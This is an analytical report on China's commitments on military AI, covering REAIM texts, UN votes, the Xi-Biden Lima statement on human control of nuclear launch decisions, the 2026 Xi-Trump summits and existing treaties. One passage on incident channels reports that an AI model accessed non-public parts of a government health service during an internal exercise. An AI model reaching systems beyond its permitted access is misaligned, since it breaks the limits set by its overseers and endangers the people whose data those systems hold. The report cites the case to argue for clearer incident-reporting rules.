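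A second resolution in 2025 was more pointed, demanding that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' list of the nine opponents includes Britain, France, Russia and the United States, but not China. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

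The three-day meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026. China's disarmament ambassador spoke, and the United States did not attend. Delegates considered measures ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that they agreed on none of these measures and that Russia rejected all binding ones. Most participants agreed that more talks would be useful. This outcome was roughly what the Assembly had requested, which UNODA describes as a meeting to share perspectives, followed by a factual summary.

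On 30 October 2026, 171 states voted in the First Committee for the third resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), a South Korean government report, does not state how China voted. After the June meeting, GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) argued that such exchanges could grow into a single, more permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance to make rules together would hinder this.

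### Why did China stop endorsing?

Beijing does not appear to have published an official reason for any of its refusals. The fullest Chinese explanation comes from an article by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state newspaper Beijing Daily, which Geopolitechs summarised. Jin argued that principles such as "responsible use" were too vague, that the declaration could entrench Western dominance, and that China needed freedom to develop military AI while it was catching up. Some of these complaints conflict, since a text that is too vague would not restrict China much. They may also reflect how the newspaper wanted readers to see the decision more than how officials made it.

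China's choices follow the content of the texts fairly closely. It endorsed the general Call to Action and, very probably, the general UN resolution of 2025. It did not join the American declaration, which promises to implement specific measures, and it abstained on the UN's nuclear demand. The Seoul text, which it declined, fits this pattern less well because its wording is mild apart from the nuclear clause. Objections to that clause cannot explain the whole pattern, because Xi accepted a similar principle in his statement with Biden two months after Seoul, and China also declined the 2026 text, which had no nuclear clause. The 2026 text had firmer language on legal reviews, but this would have added little to China's obligations, since China already has a treaty duty to review new weapons.

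China's diplomats prefer to present the matter as a question of which forum should set the rules. In A Coruña they called for the UN to play "its due role" and for rules based on broad consensus. A UN meeting is open to every member, whereas the hosts of a REAIM summit lead the drafting and choose whom to invite. A preference for the UN is consistent with China's conduct there in 2025 and 2026, but it did not stop China from endorsing the Call to Action at a REAIM summit. It also does not explain why China abstained when the General Assembly itself took up nuclear command. China's funding is also weak evidence of this preference. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that China had helped to fund a new centre on AI and security at the UN's disarmament research institute, but so had the United States, which had boycotted the June talks.

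American sponsorship is a plausible reason for China to have stayed out of the Political Declaration. China would have had to endorse its main rival's text and join meetings that the rival convened. This explanation is weaker for the REAIM summits. China endorsed the Hague text even though the United States supported it, and both countries declined the one in A Coruña. The Seoul text may have been less welcome to China because it acknowledges the Political Declaration, but it does so only in a long list of initiatives that also includes the CCW's expert group.

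Jin also described a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rivals would both gain from restraint but neither dares to go first in case the other cheats. This fits A Coruña, where the United States and China both stayed out, but not Seoul, where the United States had endorsed the text and China would not have had to go first. The declarations also involve little restraint. A government that feared cheating could endorse any of the REAIM texts and continue its weapons programmes, since there are no inspectors and most of the clauses invite states to act rather than require them to.

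China may have refused texts whose contents it could accept, as the United States seems to have done in A Coruña in 2026. The United States had included legal reviews, rigorous testing and senior oversight in its own declaration three years earlier, so it is unlikely to have refused over those ideas. Its politics had changed since then, and when it switched to voting against the UN resolution in 2025, it objected that the text might lead to "a global governance regime" for AI.

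The most likely explanation is that China is comfortable with general principles, especially at the UN, but sees little benefit in endorsing longer lists that other governments could quote against the PLA. This is only an inference, because China has made just a handful of choices and its relations with Washington changed between them.

### What declining changes

Endorsing all four texts would not have changed China's legal obligations. Steene and Jenks state that the American declaration neither adds to nor alters its endorsers' duties under international law, and the REAIM texts are also non-binding. China must still obey customary law and the treaties it has joined. It did not claim a right to let a computer launch nuclear weapons when it declined the Seoul text, and it did not withdraw from the Call to Action when it declined the Pathways to Action.

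The effect of these refusals is political. If the PLA fielded an AI system without adequate testing, other governments could not cite the American declaration or the 2026 text to accuse China of breaking its word. If states later came to treat these practices as legally required, China could also cite its refusals as evidence that it had never accepted them as law. That argument would not release it from a duty it already has by treaty.

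### Verdict on the six questions

1. **Legal form.** The Call to Action is a political commitment. China has made no commitment under the other three declarations.
2. **Who is bound.** China, politically, along with every other state that endorsed the Call to Action.
3. **The act.** To work to keep humans responsible and accountable for military decisions that involve AI, and to go on talking. The text only invites states to develop national frameworks.
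4. **Definitions.** None for responsibility, accountability or oversight.
5. **Detection.** Anyone can check whether China attends the talks. Outsiders could seldom tell whether the PLA holds its officers responsible.
6. **Consequence.** Criticism from other governments for breaking the Call to Action. Ignoring the texts it declined would break no promise made in them.

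## What did Xi agree with Biden about AI and nuclear weapons?

On 16 November 2024 Xi and Biden met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had declined the Seoul text, which had a broader nuclear clause, only two months earlier. WUTC (2024), an American public radio station, reported that China had never made such a statement before. The agreement covers only the decision itself, which is one step in a long chain of actions, and the two governments published slightly different wordings of it.

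### One sentence, two readouts

The presidents signed nothing, and each government published its own readout. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the presidents "affirmed" a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout in English, which appears in *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2024), uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed" but is otherwise the same on this point.

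The Chinese-language readout, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, reads 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, or closely translated, "should maintain human control over decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The clause has no subject, so it doesn't specify who should maintain this control. Its first character, 应, can mean "should", but Chinese treaties also use it for "shall". The clause comes at the end of a long sentence about what the two presidents believed and affirmed, so it expresses a shared view more than a duty.

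The readouts differ more in what surrounds the nuclear sentence.

| Subject | White House | China, in both languages |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decision | Need to maintain human control | The same, with a different verb |
| AI for good, and international cooperation | Included | Included |
| Risks and safety of AI systems | Need to address risks and improve safety | Absent |
| Military AI in general | Weigh the risks; develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent |

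It is odd that China's readout omits the sentence on military AI, because the wording is close to Beijing's own. A year earlier, in his Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi had asked all countries to take a prudent and responsible attitude. China probably didn't object to the idea, and may have left the sentence out only for brevity, since the readout has just one short paragraph on AI. But anyone who wants to hold China to the sentence can quote only the American account.

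The sentence about nuclear weapons does not mention AI in either English readout. In the Chinese readout, the equivalent clause doesn't mention AI either, but it ends a long sentence about AI governance. The meaning is clear enough from context, and most news reports added the words "not artificial intelligence". Some changed the wording further. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* refers to decisions to "deploy" nuclear weapons, which could include moving a missile into the field without firing it. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, carried a Reuters report that the Chinese summary echoed the American one, but that China's foreign ministry had not immediately answered a request for comment.

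The Lima sentence is best classed as a fairly soft political commitment. It is not a treaty. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, but the two countries' foreign ministers had signed those minutes. A lawyer could try to argue that Xi made a binding unilateral declaration, since he has the authority to bind China and his government published his position. But affirming a "need" is weaker than saying that China will do something, and any doubt about the scope of a declaration is resolved in favour of the state that made it.

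### From the 2022 pledges to Lima

The United States, Britain and France had taken this position before Xi and Biden agreed on it. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The three countries had made a similar promise together in the summer of 2022, in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The governments could change these policies, but both documents used the word "will". The United States also included the principle in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it from the final version that November.

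When Xi and Biden met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Shortly before, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, had publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western pledges. The Geneva meeting produced no such pledge and no joint statement. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to the technology.

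In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. According to GZERO Media, the Lima agreement came after months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. Beijing has long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce them first, and it may have seen a pledge about AI as a way to draw it into negotiations it did not want.

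The wording may help explain why China eventually agreed. The 2022 pledges and the Seoul text cover actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. China may have insisted on the shorter version, or the Americans may have offered it because they wanted an agreement before Biden left office in January.

### Which step of a nuclear decision does it cover?

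A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, or less if a submarine fires it from near the coast. A government that wants to respond before the warheads land has to complete many steps in that time, and a machine could take over any of them. The table compares the Lima sentence with the pledges the Western powers made in 2022.

| Step | What happens | Lima, 2024 | Western pledges, 2022 |
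|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and radars detect a launch | No | Partly, where the data are critical to a decision |
| Warning assessment | Officers and software judge whether an attack is real | No | Yes |
| Advice | Commanders describe the attack and the options | No | Yes |
| **Authorisation** | **A leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Transmission | The order goes out in code to the forces | Not expressly | Yes |
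| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Not expressly | Yes |
| Guidance | Computers steer the missile to its target | No | No |

Software already does much of the detection and guidance at the two ends of this chain. No person could calculate a missile's path by hand from a satellite's heat signals, and missiles have steered themselves since the 1950s. A rule that kept machines out of every step would therefore be impossible to follow, and neither the Lima statement nor the Western pledges contain one.

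It is less clear whether the agreement covers transmitting and carrying out a launch order. If Xi gave an order and a computer passed it on and fired the missiles, a person would have made the decision, so this would not breach the agreement read literally. The agreement could be read more widely, on the grounds that control over a decision should include the power to cancel it, and an automatic system that carried out an order within seconds would leave little chance to do so. But the Western governments mentioned "executing" separately, which suggests that "decision" alone does not include it.

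### Three hard cases

Suppose first that China uses an AI system to decide whether a radar signal is an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Replacing an officer like Petrov with software would not break the Lima commitment as long as a leader still made the final choice. It would break the Western pledges if no person took part in the assessment, because assessing a possible attack is among the actions most critical to informing a decision.

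In the second case, the system also recommends a response. For example, a leader has six minutes to decide, the screen shows a 97 per cent probability of attack, and the software advises launching at once. If the leader agrees, a human has made the decision, and nothing in the Lima sentence requires that the leader understand the advice or have time to question it. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, describes this danger better than either readout does. It warns of distorted information, "shortened action and response windows", and flawed outputs from systems that people may trust too much. This is the most serious gap in the Lima text, because governments are far more likely to buy software that advises leaders than software that replaces them.

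The third system would launch by itself if an enemy killed the leaders. The Soviet Union built a similar system in the 1980s, called Perimeter, to send launch orders after an attack had destroyed the high command. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to act before any missile was launched. A system with such a crew would satisfy the Lima sentence, which does not specify which human must be in control.

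A fully automatic version ought to fail, since everyone who could have controlled the decision would be dead. But the sentence does not mention orders given in advance, so a government that wanted such a system could argue that its leaders had already made the decision and the machine was only carrying it out. That argument is weak because the leaders would have chosen a rule, and software would have judged whether the facts met it, perhaps wrongly and with nobody left to object.

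### What does it cost China?

How much the Lima commitment restricts China depends on when China plans to retaliate. Under its pledge of no first use, China would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. If it waited until the warheads had landed, it could take hours or days to decide, and a machine that decided in seconds would be of little use. China also reserves authority over nuclear weapons for the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. A party so anxious to control its own officers has no obvious reason to hand its most dangerous weapons to a computer. The commitment would restrict a force like that very little.

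The Lima agreement may restrict China more if China moves to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads arrive. For several years the Pentagon has said in its annual reports on the PLA that China is building this ability, with new silos, radars and warning satellites. Chinese officers would then have only minutes to judge an attack, and AI could help them do it faster. The agreement would still let China automate the detection, the assessment and the advice, but not the order to launch.

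A state with a smaller arsenal than its rival's might fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders and destroy its communications at the same time. It might then want a system that retaliates automatically. China has more reason for this fear than the United States does. The commitment rules out such a system, but China isn't known to have one, and it could still meet much of the danger by giving surviving commanders authority to act or by sending more missiles to sea.

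### Old practice or a new precedent?

Sceptics can argue that Xi's statement to Biden only described existing practice, because the word "maintain" implies that humans already have control and will keep it. No nuclear-armed state is known to let a machine decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. Other governments say the principle is not new, and the UN resolution records that France and Britain regard theirs as "long-standing policy". India told the General Assembly's First Committee in November 2025 that humans would take any decision to use its weapons, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

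The Biden administration considered the statement more significant. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the president's national security adviser called it an important step on AI risk and stressed that the two countries had never made it before. He added that they could "manage risk in vital areas" even while competing, a remark the American Presidency Project also preserves. At the same meeting, the presidents disagreed about Taiwan, Russia's war in Ukraine, cyberattacks and American limits on technology exports. China had broken off arms control talks over Taiwan in July, but in November it agreed to the sentence about nuclear weapons without first getting its way on Taiwan.

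The one-sentence agreement is limited evidence that the two governments can keep AI separate from their other disputes. Keeping it separate would mean continuing AI talks through the next dispute, and the Geneva channel never held a second meeting under Biden. The timing also made agreement easy, because Biden had two months left in office and could not ask for much more. China gained a reputation for responsibility while giving up little.

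The sceptics are right that it is hard to name anything China has stopped doing, but they give too little weight to how the agreement could affect future decisions. If an adviser proposes an automatic launch system in 2035, opponents inside the Chinese government will be able to cite Xi's own position. Outsiders will be able to cite it too, along with Xi's statement to Biden at the same meeting that "China has always honored its words", which China's Ministry of Commerce reported.

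### Why nobody can inspect the software

Satellites can count missile silos because silos are large and hard to move, but the software in a command bunker leaves nothing for them to photograph. Under the US-Russian treaty New START, inspectors visited missile bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles. They had no access to the programs that would handle a launch order.

If China let American inspectors in, they would first have to confirm that the program they were reading was the one running on every working machine, and Chinese engineers could install a different one after they left. If the program used machine learning, the inspectors would learn little from reading it, because its behaviour would depend on a vast set of numbers produced by training. They could test the system on simulated attacks, but they couldn't be sure that it would behave the same way in a real one.

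Inspectors would also have to look beyond the software, because a system that advises an officer and one that gives the order itself may have almost identical code and differ only in whether someone has connected the output to the launch network. The officer's role may be just as hard to judge, since inspectors could confirm that a person must press a button without knowing whether anyone has ever refused.

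China, like every other nuclear power, has a good reason to refuse such a visit. Inspectors who understood a command system might find a way to jam it, break into it or feed it false information. If China believed the United States could do this, it would fear losing the ability to retaliate and might put its missiles on higher alert. That could increase the risk of the accidental war that the inspections were meant to prevent.

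Most proposals are therefore for confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The UN resolution asks nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that AI in their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other governments, as far as security allows, how they implement those policies. Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it did not set out concretely how the work should continue.

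Some measures would need no new institution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has urged each country to review its own command systems for errors and weaknesses and to announce that it has done so. The US Congress ordered such a review in 2021. The five recognised nuclear powers could also define "human control" in their joint glossary of nuclear terms. China has exchanged notices of missile launches with Russia under a 2009 agreement, so it does not oppose modest arrangements in principle.

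A published doctrine would give Chinese officers and engineers a rule to follow, though it would not prove what the software does. To abandon the rule, the government would have to change it openly or lie about it. At present, China could change its practice without contradicting any public description of its command system.

### What the two governments have done since

The first test of the agreement came in 2025, when Mexico proposed the UN resolution. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Bjertén and Varella, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, 2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained when the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

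The resolution cites the Lima sentence and urges other states to make similar declarations, but China withheld its support and the United States voted against it. Neither position is necessarily a retreat from Lima, because the resolution goes well beyond what the two countries agreed there. It also covers the warning and transmission steps, which the Lima sentence leaves out.

India's explanation shows how a government can accept the narrower principle and still abstain. India argued that states do not yet share an understanding of the main concepts, that AI could improve nuclear command in some respects, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. China could make the same arguments. But it would find it harder to object to the request for published policies, because its November 2025 white paper says that openness about "intentions and policies" is the most useful kind.

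A government's vote doesn't reliably show whether it accepts human control. Britain and France opposed a resolution that quotes their own, broader pledge. The resolution cites the United States only for the Lima sentence, although the United States joined Britain and France in making that pledge in 2022. Egypt voted in favour, but regretted that the nuclear powers had not supported the text even after Mexico weakened it to win them over. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026.

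China again called for human control of AI in September 2026, after Xi met Trump in Washington. Lonergan reports that the Chinese readout said "AI must be kept under human control", which she takes as an echo of the Lima statement. The wording is firmer than Lima's, because "must" is stronger than affirming a need. But it does not single out nuclear weapons, so it adds nothing on who may decide to use them. A government that believes AI in general must stay under human control presumably believes the same of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

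States without nuclear weapons have continued to press those that have them. On 4 December 2026, at a conference reviewing the UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons, the 75 countries committed to abolishing them called on the nuclear-armed states to keep theirs under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). China and the other eight nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. None of them has joined the treaty, so their absence reveals little about their views on AI.

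### Verdict on the six questions

1. **Legal form.** A political commitment, which each government published in its own readout. It has no signed text and no legal force.
2. **Who is bound.** China and the United States, politically, although the Chinese version does not name who must act.
3. **The act.** To keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. AI may still detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response.
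4. **Definitions.** None for "control" or "decision". The sentence does not settle whether leaders may authorise a launch in advance.
5. **Detection.** Close to impossible before a launch, and perhaps after one, because outsiders could not easily tell whether a person or a machine had given the order.
6. **Consequence.** If a breach came to light in peacetime, China would face protests and more distrust from Washington. If a machine started a nuclear war, the broken promise would hardly matter.

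## What did the 2026 summits between Xi and Trump add?

Xi met President Trump three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. By its own accounts, China agreed to talk to the United States about AI and to set up ways of communicating in an emergency. It accepted no specific limit on what the PLA may build or use. After Shenzhen the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a much stronger agreement, under which humans would take part in any military decision made by AI. The Chinese readouts of the meeting do not mention such an agreement.

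### What each government published

In May, Xi and Trump agreed only that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI and improving its governance, but did not mention its military use.

The September visit produced more. China's summary, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh and mentions a memorandum between the two armed forces in a closing sentence after the list. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's own fact sheet. Both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a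 new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

| Subject | China's account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Exchange views on risks and benefits; next exchange in November | The same; next exchange by November |
| Name of the technology (September) | "AI" throughout | The leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
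| Military crisis communication (September) | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" | Work on it will speed up |
| Human control (November) | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control | Bessent: the leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions |

The two accounts of the AI dialogue have almost the same wording, which suggests that officials settled the text together. They differ in what they call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", a term China does not seem to have adopted. In the Chinese-language readout of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump uses the term but Xi still speaks of "artificial intelligence".

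### Promises to talk

Most of what the two governments agreed to in 2026 obliges them to talk. A state can keep such a promise by sending officials to a meeting, without changing anything its military does. A promise about conduct, such as the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, rules out certain actions. Promises to talk are easier to check, because outsiders can usually find out whether a meeting took place.

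The AI dialogue began at a round of trade talks shortly before the Washington summit. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can discuss accidents involving commercial AI, but they have no authority over the PLA. The American side has also limited what the dialogue may lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

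It is doubtful whether the November round took place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. A spokeswoman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs suggested asking the "competent authorities", without naming them. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither appears to have reported a meeting by early December. Unless officials met without announcing it, or the two sides count what their leaders said in Shenzhen about AI as the November round, both governments missed the only deadline they had set themselves on AI.

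The incident channel could become more demanding than the dialogue, because a government that had to report its own accidents would sometimes have to reveal what it would rather hide. But the September texts contain only a promise to establish the channel. EconoTimes reported Bessent's idea that each government should swiftly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models, but China's list does not include it.

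The threshold for a warning is also missing. Before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet does not define an "incident". Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of notice each side would give.

A recent accident shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI, an American AI company, disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing could easily have taken the intrusion for an American cyberattack. The published terms do not specify whether Washington would have had to call, how quickly,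 or what Beijing should have done next. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

It is unclear whether the channel covers weapons. China's phrase "AI incidents" is broad enough to include a PLA drone that fires at the wrong ship, but Bessent was describing incidents with AI models. In mid-November he said the two countries were still establishing the channel, and neither had announced who would staff it. It was probably not working by early December.

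The military memorandum is the only one of these promises that mentions the armed forces. It concerns crisis communication and prevention in general, and China's announcement does not link it to AI. The announcement also does not define a crisis or specify who would call whom and whether the other side would have to answer. Governments normally use a memorandum of understanding when they do not intend to create legal duties, so even a signed one would probably be a political commitment.

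The memorandum could still matter for military AI. If an autonomous Chinese vessel rammed an American ship, the Americans would first want to know whether anyone had ordered it. But a line of communication is useful only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on military talks and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That fairly describes the aim, but neither Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting, almost eight weeks later, mentions the memorandum, the channel or the AI dialogue, so the readouts are no evidence that any of the three had progressed.

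### What did Xi agree to in Shenzhen?

Bessent gave his account to the television channel CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions of the agreement from the same interview:

- **Any decision:** "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
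- **Major actions:** SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- **The launch:** "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

According to Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has the same sentence. Neither version mentions weapons or armed forces in connection with AI.

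Both readouts also present human control as Xi's own view, separately from what the two sides agreed, which was to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan is meant to put the leaders' shared understandings into practice, so it could eventually include military AI, but neither readout includes that commitment.

Xi's sentence and the action plan can therefore be attributed to China, but Bessent's three versions cannot, because an American minister has no power to make promises for China. An American fact sheet could show what Washington believes Xi accepted, but only a Chinese or joint text would show that Beijing accepts it too. As president, Xi could bind China with a spoken statement, but only if it were public and clear. Two presidents might in theory make a binding agreement in private, but a lawyer would have to prove what they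 said, and Bessent alone has given three versions.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Even if Beijing never contradicts Bessent, its silence will be weak evidence of consent, since governments often ignore what foreign officials say on television. Xi and Trump could also have published an agreed sentence, as Xi and Biden each did after Lima. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, they did issue a joint declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin.

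Still, Bessent probably did not invent the agreement. China has called for human control of weapons since 2021, and Xi's sentence is in line with that position. Bessent had also listed human authority over consequential decisions as an expected American agenda item for the November AI talks, so somebody probably raised it. China's readout of the Lima meeting had also left out military AI, so its silence on the subject in November was not necessarily a denial.

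In public, Trump sounded more reluctant than Xi. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. The most likely explanation is that Xi agreed in general terms and Bessent, who was presenting the trip's achievements, reported something firmer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments' readouts mention military AI, it will be much easier to say what China has accepted.

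### Testing Bessent's words

If China did accept Bessent's account, its duties would depend on which version it accepted. The table applies each version to four imaginary cases.

| Case | Any decision | Major actions | The launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software starts a missile attack on an air base without an order | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A commander orders an offensive, and drones pick their own targets within it | Breach, if picking a target is a decision | Arguable | No breach |
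| A patrol drone sinks a fishing boat on its own | Breach | Depends on "major" | Depends on "major" |
| An officer approves 200 targets in a minute on software's advice | No breach | No breach | No breach |

Bessent did not explain what makes an action "major". It could be the size of the force, the number of people likely to die or the political consequences, and an action can be major by one of these measures but minor by another. Using a single drone to shoot down a crewed aircraft over the Taiwan Strait would be a tiny operation, but it could start a war. A cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity might involve no soldiers or weapons in the usual sense.

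Being "involved" is also a much weaker requirement than being in control. The officer in the last row is involved even though he has less than a third of a second for each target, and the technician who switched the system on that morning is arguably involved too. None of the three versions requires the person to understand the decision, have time to reconsider it or have the authority to stop it.

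The drones that pick their own targets are the most important case because many armies want such weapons. Using them clearly complies with the version about launching operations, since a human ordered the offensive. Under the version about major actions, a critic could object that the drones carry out part of a major action autonomously, and their owner could reply that a commander was responsible for the whole action.

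Only the version about any decision would clearly restrict the drones, and it is hard to believe either government meant it literally. Read strictly, it would also forbid a ship's air-defence gun from firing automatically at an incoming missile, unless a sailor watching the screen counts as involved. If so, someone watching the drones probably counts too.

The phrase "super intelligence" creates another loophole. The White House uses it as a new name for AI, but most people understand it to mean a system far more capable than humans. A government could therefore say that the term doesn't cover software that helps a cheap drone recognise a tank.

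The safest reading is therefore the narrowest one, that a human must order a major operation before it begins. Even this would go further than the Lima statement, because it would cover conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. But it would constrain China little, because the Party already wants firm command of its army. It also wouldn't cover most of the weapons that governments were arguing about in Geneva that same week.

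Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. His claim is easy to believe if the agreement is read narrowly, because it would then not stop either country from developing anything.

### The declaration with Putin

The joint declaration by Xi, Trump and Putin does not appear to cover AI. The Reuters report *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) lists the declaration's main points, and none mentions AI. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and pledged to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration also addresses UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts.

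Unlike the reported understanding on military AI, the declaration is a joint text, but it is still only a political commitment. Putin, one of the three who issued it, told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with it, which is good evidence that the three did not intend to be legally bound.

The promised dialogue on nuclear risks is the part most relevant to military AI. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, so agreeing to any such dialogue is a concession. American officials could use it to ask whether China would let software assess a missile warning, which the Lima sentence permits. But the declaration gives no date for the dialogue, so China could delay it for years without breaking its word.

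### Verdict on the six questions

1. **Legal form.** Political commitments, nearly all of them to talk. Xi's sentence on human control is a statement of opinion, and Bessent's account is one American official's report of a private conversation.
2. **Who is bound.** China and the United States, politically. The two militaries are to conclude the memorandum.
3. **The act.** To hold an AI dialogue, open an incident channel, conclude a memorandum and draw up an action plan. China's own texts do not require the PLA to give up any weapon or use of AI.
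4. **Definitions.** None for "incident", "crisis" or "human control". Bessent's account does not define "major" or "involved".
5. **Detection.** Fairly easy for meetings and signed documents, if the governments announce them. Outsiders might never learn of an AI incident that a government kept to itself.
6. **Consequence.** More distrust, but no legal claim. A government that failed to report an accident would also risk having the other side mistake it for an attack.

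## Which existing treaties already limit China's military AI?

Treaties that never mention AI already govern how China may build, sell and use weapons that contain it. China must work out whether using a new weapon would be lawful, limit the harm its attacks do to civilians, and refuse some exports. Unlike the summit promises of 2026, these are legal duties. But China mostly judges for itself whether it has met them, because it has accepted no court or inspector that can overrule it.

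### What China has joined

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which China ratified in 1956, protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians under enemy control. Most of the rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which covers wars between states. China acceded to it on 14 September 1983, and it took effect for China in March 1984, according to the treaty database of WIPO, a UN agency (*First Protocol of 1949 Geneva Conventions*). The ICRC noted at the time that China was the first permanent member of the Security Council to join. The United States has never ratified the protocol.

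China made one reservation to Additional Protocol I, declining a paragraph on extradition because Chinese legislation then had no provisions on the subject. China has had an extradition law since 2000, so that reason no longer applies, but the treaty database still lists the reservation. The reservation could make it harder to bring a war crimes suspect to trial abroad. Neither it nor China's reservations to the Geneva Conventions, which mainly concern prisoners and neutral intermediaries, affect the rules on weapons and targets.

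China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW describes China as a party to the convention and its five protocols. Apart from the ban on blinding lasers, the protocols on incendiary weapons and landmines matter most here. An attacker may not drop incendiary weapons from the air on a military target inside a concentration of civilians, even from a drone with very good software. Under the amended mines protocol, if a state scatters anti-personnel mines by aircraft or artillery, at least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

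The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons. China deposited its accession on 6 July 2020 and was to become a party that October, according to Control Arms' *China joins the ATT* (2020). The United Nations' depositary notice, *Arms Trade Treaty* (2020), records that China also applied the treaty to Hong Kong and Macao.

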